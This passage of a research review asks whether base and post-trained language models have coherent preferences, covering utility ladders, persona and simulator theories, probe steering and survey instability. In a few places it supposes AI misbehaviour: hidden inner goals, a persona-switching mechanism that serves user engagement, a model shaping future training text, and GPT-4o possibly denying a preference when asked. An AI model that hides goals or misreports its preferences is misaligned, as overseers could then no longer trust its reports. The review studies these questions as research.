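Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) included a base model, GLM-4.5 Base, in *Incoherent Values*. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that a real preference should carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A after A is improved.

The test started with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders, and 100 ladders remained after checks by people and another model. Each step was compared with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order, to measure how often the tested model chose the step over the statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves.

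The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because it dips from 0.50 to 0.48. A looser measure, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, uses the individual choices to check whether higher steps win more often overall than chance would explain, so a curve can dip and still pass. The table shows the percentage of curves that pass each test for some of the 16 model configurations.

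| Model | Never falls | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid (post-trained), reasoning off | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | 87.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5 | 77.2 |

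The base model had the lowest score on the strict test and the second highest on the looser one. The average of 59.5% includes the base model; without it, the average is 62.8%. Among the assistants, larger models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama did better than either GPT-5.4 model with reasoning off. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering improved coherence more than increasing their size.

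### Why the two tests disagree

Three invented curves show how the tests can come apart.

| Win rates from the worst step to the best | Never falls? | Clear rise? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.31, 0.29, 0.45, 0.58, 0.56, 0.74 | No | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

The first curve rises a long way but fails the strict test because it dips twice by 0.02. The third passes even though the improvements have no effect on the model's choices. Flat curves seem to be common. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% passed the strict test without a detectable rise.

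The way Ajayi and colleagues ran the models probably widens the gap. According to their list of configurations, they scored GLM-4.5 Base from its log probabilities, whereas the other models wrote answers at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Ten near-identical answers in each order produce win rates close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so neighbouring steps often tie, and a tie counts as a pass. Probabilities almost never tie, so the base model had to get all six steps in the right direction.

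A third measure supports this reading. For each curve, the researchers found the closest curve that moves in only one direction and calculated how much of the variation in win rates it explained. The average for the base model was 96.4%. If its win rates could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, a rising curve with a dip could score at most about 92%. A steadily falling curve would score 100%, but at most 12.6% of the base model's curves could have fallen steadily, since the rest rose significantly. With only those three values, the average could not have exceeded about 94%, so the win rates must have taken finer values, and most of the dips were probably small. Seven different values in random order would pass the strict test only once in 5,040 times, or 0.02%, so a pass rate of 10.1% is a sign of considerable order.

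According to a footnote in the results table, the researchers lacked the hardware to measure how often the base model picks the higher of two steps from the same ladder. The other models did so 91% to 99% of the time, which is the paper's evidence that they recognise the order of the steps but fail to follow it elsewhere. The paper has no such evidence for the base model. The supplement describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which can't be true of most curves because the Jonckheere–Terpstra test counts only rises.

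Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether knowing the step helps to predict choices they had held back. For the base model, it helped significantly on 99% of the ladders. They scored the predictions by how often a choice that the step won received a higher predicted probability than one that it lost. The base model's score was 0.79 with the real steps and 0.59 with the steps shuffled. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, the scores were 0.96 and 0.76, so knowing the step improved prediction by about the same amount for both models.

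So GLM-4.5 Base responds to the content of the outcomes when each outcome appears under both letters equally often. The lettered opinion questions rarely showed such a response in older base models. But the ladders are an easier test than a survey, since nearly everyone agrees which step is better, and a model can track improvements within each ladder without ranking contested outcomes consistently. The result also comes from a single recent base model, whose training data may have included text written by AI assistants.

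### Two assistants from the same base model

If a ranking comes from pretraining, two assistants built on the same base model should rank outcomes similarly. The eight models in Hung's *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) include one such pair, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3.

Hung used five methods to ask models about 15 outcomes that concern their own situation, such as shutdown, human oversight and keeping memories between conversations. One was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*, and in another, models predicted which option they would choose. In two others, Hung raised a stated penalty until the model gave up points to avoid it, describing the penalty in numbers in one and in words in the other. In the last, Hung asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

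Averaged over the five methods, the two models' preferences had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's preferences had a correlation of 0.60 with those of a DeepSeek model that shares none of its weights.

Noise could explain much of this. Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of the questions, and its preferences correlated weakly with those of every model, at 0.26 or less. Random error shrinks a correlation according to

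observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning the share of each profile's variance that isn't random error. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.1 and 0.5, the expected correlation would be about 0.18. With only 15 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 also runs from roughly −0.47 to 0.55. Hung accepts that the result is consistent with post-training shaping the preferences but does not establish it.

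A cleaner measurement of one pair of models could show that models with the same base weights can have different preferences. Because both models are assistants, it couldn't show whether the base model had a ranking that one developer replaced or had no ranking at all. It also couldn't show how much post-training usually matters, since Nous Research may have changed Llama more or less than most developers would.

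Hung's main result is that the measured differences between models' preferences depended mostly on the method, which is a problem for any claim about a model's ranking. After dropping three models with too many missing scores, including both from the Llama pair, Hung split these differences into a part that held across the five methods and a part that changed with the method, which made up 87.6% of the total. In simulated data with no effect of method, the part that changed stayed below 36.5% in 95% of runs. Forced choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' predictions of those choices, but −0.29 with the method that described costs in words. With 15 outcomes, −0.29 is hard to tell from zero, but either way the two methods did not agree. A model can thus rank outcomes consistently in one format without that ranking carrying over to another.

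### Coherence across checkpoints

Researchers can also investigate where coherence comes from by measuring it at different points in training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted Thurstonian utilities while testing ways to give a model new beliefs. They trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, using ordinary next-token prediction. In one condition they trained the post-trained model directly. In the other, called grafting, they trained the base model and then added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model.

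They measure coherence as decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first. In the three-outcome example, the probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.96 give 0.45, 0.77 and 0.93, an average of 0.72. The cyclic model scores 0 because its fitted probabilities are all 0.50. The table gives scores multiplied by 100.

| Post-trained model | Before the documents | Trained directly | Grafted |
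|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

All of these scores, including those in the first column, come from post-trained models, so they measure how well an assistant's coherence survives further training, not how coherent the base model was. Nutter and colleagues suspect that direct training does more harm because it interferes with the post-training that made the model coherent. The results fit that idea, since returning to document prediction halved decisiveness in two of the three models. But the researchers also note that fine-tuning commonly lowers decisiveness, so the drop may reflect general damage rather than the loss of something post-training added.

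A base model's decisiveness score would also need careful interpretation, because it measures the strength of preferences more than their order. A model that ranked all 500 outcomes perfectly but chose the higher-ranked one only 55% of the time would score 10. Judging by the ladders, base models may well be closer to that case than to having no ranking.

### What a good fit can and cannot rule out

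Any procedure that gives each outcome a single number and picks the higher one never produces cycles. Sorting the 500 outcomes by the length of their descriptions would give a perfectly transitive ranking, and utilities would fit it very well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices follow a common scale, but it doesn't show what the scale measures.

One possible explanation for a consistent ranking is word association. "Devastation" appears in unpleasant contexts and "poverty rates decline" in pleasant ones, so a model that favoured the more pleasant text would rank most outcomes sensibly. It would also do fairly well on the ladders, although Ajayi and colleagues revised ladders that relied on stronger adjectives. The other possible explanation is that the model predicts what people would choose. People broadly agree about asteroids and money, so accurate predictions of their choices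 would also look like a coherent set of values.

*Utility Engineering* contains evidence that a model can produce rankings for other people. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct make the same kind of choices in the role of various US politicians. Its rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. If the rankings were mostly noise, those for two politicians with similar views could not correlate so closely.

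Mazeika and colleagues reply to sceptics with several kinds of evidence. The random model's poor fit shows that the choices are not noise, but they could still come from word association or prediction. More relevant evidence is that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different option labels, and after long stretches of unrelated computer code. This rules out a ranking tied to particular English words, but not one based on pleasant associations that are shared across languages.

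Choices about gambles are harder to explain by word association. A model's utility for a 50% chance of $100 should equal the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. More capable models came closer to this, which requires some weighing of probabilities. But a model that was only predicting a sensible person's choices would also need to weigh probabilities.

A ranking that few people would endorse is the best evidence that a model isn't simply predicting people's stated views. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also say that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Predicting what most people would say is unlikely to produce that ranking, but an association between country names and other words might, as might something GPT-4o learned in post-training.

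Their broadest reply is that a ranking that predicts what an assistant does in other settings is just as important even if it reflects a bias in the training data. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. To extend that argument to a base model, researchers would have to show that its ranking also predicts its choices in other settings, including in text by very different speakers.

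Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking which of two outcomes the model would rather avoid. A model that favours pleasant text would still choose the pleasant outcome, while one that follows the question would reverse its choices. The base models that Christian and colleagues tested passed a similar check when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Passing would count against word association, but a model that predicts people's choices would also pass.

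## Theories of what a base model's answer expresses

Suppose researchers ask a base model about a gun law, average its answers over every order of the options, and find a probability of 55% on "Support". At least three accounts could explain that number. On the format-noise account, the model has no opinion about the law, and the 5 points above 50% come from wording, layout and chance. On the persona account, the model can predict what many kinds of people would write, and the text before the question determines whose answer it gives. On the weak-leaning account, the model itself slightly favours the law, and poor questioning hides most of that preference.

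### What each account predicts

| Test | Format noise | Personas | Weak leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Answers follow the letter or position, and averaging leaves an even split | Little change, if the model can handle the format | A small preference survives averaging |
| Free-text interviews | Replies bear no steady relation to the question | Replies vary roughly as people's writing does | Replies tilt the same way as in other formats |
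| Added context | Only surface patterns matter, such as a run of "yes" | Answers move to those of the speaker described | Answers move, but keep the same tilt for every speaker |
| Post-training | The developers' data alone set the direction | Training picks out a speaker the model could already imitate | Training with the tilt is easier than training against it |

Different theories can explain the same model's answers in different formats. Format noise explains the near-even averages of older base models in lettered surveys, and probably many published alignment scores. It poorly explains the interview results, in which recent base models' answers differed most between the groups that differ most in real life, so it is wrong as a general theory of base models, even if it is right about many of the surveys.

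The persona and weak-leaning accounts are harder to tell apart. The table shows how three hypothetical models answer the question from the silicon sampling example, in which 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy.

| Invented model | As a Democrat | As a Republican | No speaker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format noise | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Personas, with three-quarters of the text by Democrats | 90% | 20% | 72.5% |
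| Weak leaning, with balanced text | 93% | 27% | 60% |

The weak leaning adds 0.4 to the log odds of support, ln(p/(1 − p)), for every speaker. Only the answers for named speakers distinguish the last two models, because the leaning model overstates support in both parties, while a persona model that gave too little weight to the party label would understate support among Democrats and overstate it among Republicans.

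### Simulators and role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out the persona account for base models. It builds on a 2022 proposal by the pseudonymous writer janus, which treats the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The simulator maintains a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, rather than one character fixed in advance, and each new sentence narrows the distribution.

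They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one before answering, whereas a language model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without having picked an object. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one, but regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits the same answers equally well.

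On the persona account, two samples of the same poll question represent two possible respondents, so a disagreement between them isn't a change of mind. The account predicts coherence within a transcript but not between transcripts. If a simulated respondent argues for gun control, for example, later answers in that transcript should fit someone who would argue for it. The base models that filled in whole census questionnaires failed to produce realistic respondents, but that failure isn't evidence that the models have opinions of their own.

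Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". When users coax a chatbot into making threats, they have found one of the many characters its training text supports rather than the base model's real nature. By the same reasoning, a fierce political answer from a base model does not reveal its true politics.

Pretraining gives this view some support. The model predicts documents that already exist, and its predictions don't change what it sees next. Training therefore never rewards the model for causing one outcome rather than another, and one would normally expect a goal to develop through such rewards.

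### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the persona account to assistants. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a job reference. The colleague secretly wants the same job, and in the continuation he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model has to represent what he wants, but nobody would conclude that the model wants the job. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute goals to characters like him, but much riskier to attribute them to the model.

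On their theory, each post-training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating. Suppose a base model starts with equal odds on a left-leaning and a right-leaning assistant, and the left-leaning one is twice as likely to give each training answer. After ten answers, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the left-leaning assistant. If the base model had started at 60/40 in favour of the right-leaning assistant, the odds would still be about 683 to 1 for the left-leaning one.

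If training works anything like this, an assistant's politics are almost no evidence of a small leaning in its base model. That would fit the finding that two ordinary instruction datasets moved the same base model to different positions on immigration. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack.

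They are also unsure whether personas explain everything an assistant does. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask. In the operating-system view, at the other extreme, the model runs characters as neutrally as a computer runs programs. Between these, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches personas to serve an end none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. These doubts mostly concern post-trained models. A footnote sets aside, without arguing against it, the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent that uses prediction for its own purposes.

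### Looking for preferences outside the personas

One of their experiments did test a base model as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the assistant must do, and the text breaks off just before the result. The researchers made 50 prompts by pairing each of five tasks the assistant likes with each of five it dislikes, and swapping the sides of the coin. When heads meant working out a dice probability and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water, Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The assistant's preferences affected Claude's predictions throughout, while the base model typically put the probability of each side near 50%.

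This is a clever test because no persona's preference should affect the result. A coin flip is random, and the model is completing the user's words, not the assistant's. A lean toward one outcome would therefore suggest that a preference has spread beyond the persona. The base model showed no such lean, but the tasks came from a list of what the finished assistant likes and dislikes, and a base model might have different preferences, if it has any. Because the prompt describes a coin flip, the evidence for 50% is also so strong that a weak preference might have no visible effect. Researchers could repeat the test with outcomes that the base model itself ranks far apart in paired choices.

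Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of two post-trained models. They rated each model's preference for thousands of tasks based on its choices between pairs, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict those ratings. In Gemma 3 27B, the ratings of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's ratings, with a correlation of 0.24. Adding the probe's direction to the internal activity for one task and subtracting it for the other controlled the choice under all six personas tested. On average, the share of choices for the steered task rose from about 5% to about 95% as the researchers varied the strength and sign of this change.

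Gemma seems to reuse part of one rating system for characters with different preferences, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that holds for all of them. The reuse also has limits, since the probes essentially did not transfer between the default assistant in Qwen 3.5 122B and a version fine-tuned into a sadist. Nobody has yet shown whether a base model has such a rating system, and finding one would not tell us whose preferences it represented.

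### Objections to the persona account

Some philosophers accept that preferences belong to characters but deny that the characters are mere pretence. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* argues that the characters have minds and exist in the exchange between a user and a model, not inside the model.

In that 2026 paper's account, a single character can continue even while several different models produce its words. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise attributes "quasi-desires" to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, not to the abstract model. If either is right, it may make little sense to ask what a base model prefers apart from any conversation.

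In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan later allowed that a longer lifetime and lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires. A base model lacks both when it answers isolated poll questions.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* challenges the claim that prediction training never rewards influence. If a model explains a formula well, people may repeat the explanation in papers and blogs that the next model trains on. Training could then favour computations that make the world's text more like their own output, and a base model could acquire tendencies that don't come from any human writer. This seems possible in principle, but it needs several rounds of training, and a survey of a single model could not detect it.

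*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, but its argument depends on heavy reinforcement learning after pretraining. *On the functional self of LLMs* says there is no apparent reason for a base model to identify with any of the people it predicts, and asks instead whether a lasting self forms during post-training.

A more basic worry is that the persona account is too easy to confirm. For almost any answer, a researcher can propose a persona who would give it. The account is testable only when the prompt specifies the speaker and the researcher knows how such people answer. The account would then lose support if the model chose whichever option was labeled A after every reordering, or if its answers leaned the same way for every speaker.

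### People who fail the same tests

Pollsters met this problem long before language models existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin, the share giving matching answers is

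s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.30, so about 70% of respondents would have had no real opinion. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the answers four years apart would have matched less well, so Converse concluded that many people were answering more or less at random.

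Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the instability, and that people's underlying attitudes were much steadier. His view is close to the weak-leaning account of base models.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation in 1992. They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose someone has six reasons to support rent control and four to oppose it, and each time answers with the majority of three reasons drawn at random. Even though the reasons never change, that person will support rent control in two-thirds of interviews and give matching answers in only 5/9, or 56%, of pairs of interviews, close to the 50% expected from coin flips.

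Many people also give unstable answers to survey questions, so instability alone can't show that base models have nothing like an opinion. The persona account resembles Zaller and Feldman's theory, with the prompt making some of the stored material more salient, but the two differ in several ways.

A small base model that picks the letter A whichever answer it labels is not choosing on the basis of a consideration, and few human respondents answer this way. A base model's even split between answers may also reflect a divided crowd rather than one undecided person. Researchers could test this by reading the interview transcripts. Replies that weigh both sides would suggest simulated ambivalence, while replies that fall into two firm camps would suggest a crowd.

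People who answer at random about electric power still show preferences when they choose jobs, avoid pain and look after their children, so nobody concludes from Converse's figures that they want nothing. A base model produces only text, so observers have no other behavior in which to look for preferences.

### From unstable answers to no preferences

It is tempting to argue that because base models give no stable survey answers, coherent preferences must first appear in post-training. That argument needs three further premises:

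1. If a base model had coherent preferences, some of them would concern the subjects of the surveys.
2. Those preferences would affect its answers to a prompt that names no speaker.
3. The survey method would detect the effect.

If a base model has preferences at all, there is no particular reason to expect them to be about the topics in a Pew questionnaire. The surveys cover gun laws, household finances and whether someone has given birth in the past year, which matter to people because of the lives they lead. A chess program, for example, consistently pursues checkmate without having preferences about any of these subjects.

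The second premise has a deeper problem. Given such a prompt, the model predicts what an unidentified writer would say, and training works against any preference that distorts this prediction. If half of the relevant documents support a gun law, a model that predicts support with a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.714, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts 50%. The difference is small, but over enough text it pushes the model towards 50%. An inner goal that did not affect the predictions would avoid this penalty, but a survey would not detect it, however well designed.

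As for the third premise, lettered options gave near-even averages even on questions where a sensible forecast would be lopsided, so the method can evidently miss things a model has learned.

None of this is evidence that hidden goals exist. The better argument against them is that pretraining gives a model no obvious reason to develop any, and that argument doesn't depend on surveys. The surveys directly address a narrower claim, that an assistant's strong political opinions were already present in its base model. Unstable or politically mixed answers count against that claim, at least for the models that researchers tested.

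Asking a model to choose between two outcomes avoids some of the subject problem, and the one base model in the ladder test responded sensibly to better and worse outcomes. This weakens the claim that its choices show no coherent preferences, though a model that only predicted what people want would order the outcomes the same way.

### From a matching stance to a preference

The opposite argument starts from the finding that some base models lean the same way as their pretraining text. If both favour environmental protection, it seems natural to say that the model has acquired the preference.

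A perfect predictor with no preferences would match its training text exactly, so a close match doesn't show whether the model has a preference or is only predicting well. A preference would be easier to recognise where the model's answers differ from the text, although bad formatting and ordinary errors also cause differences.

People also get their opinions from their surroundings. Someone who grows up among hunters and comes to oppose gun control has a real opinion. Whether a stance counts as an opinion depends on its effects rather than its source. This person can explain the case for gun control without being converted, and will probably vote against such laws. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, accordingly examines a model's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations. A survey answer reveals only a disposition to continue one kind of text, and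 in a base model that disposition is supposed to change when the text suggests a different writer.

A leaning can have effects even if it is not a preference, so developers have reason to measure it either way. For example, reward models seem to inherit word associations from the models they start from, and those associations then affect which answers an assistant learns to give. Evidence of a preference would be stronger if the training text were evenly divided on a policy question and the base model still favoured one side, regardless of which speaker the prompt described or how researchers arranged the options. Neither the text nor the format could easily explain that result.
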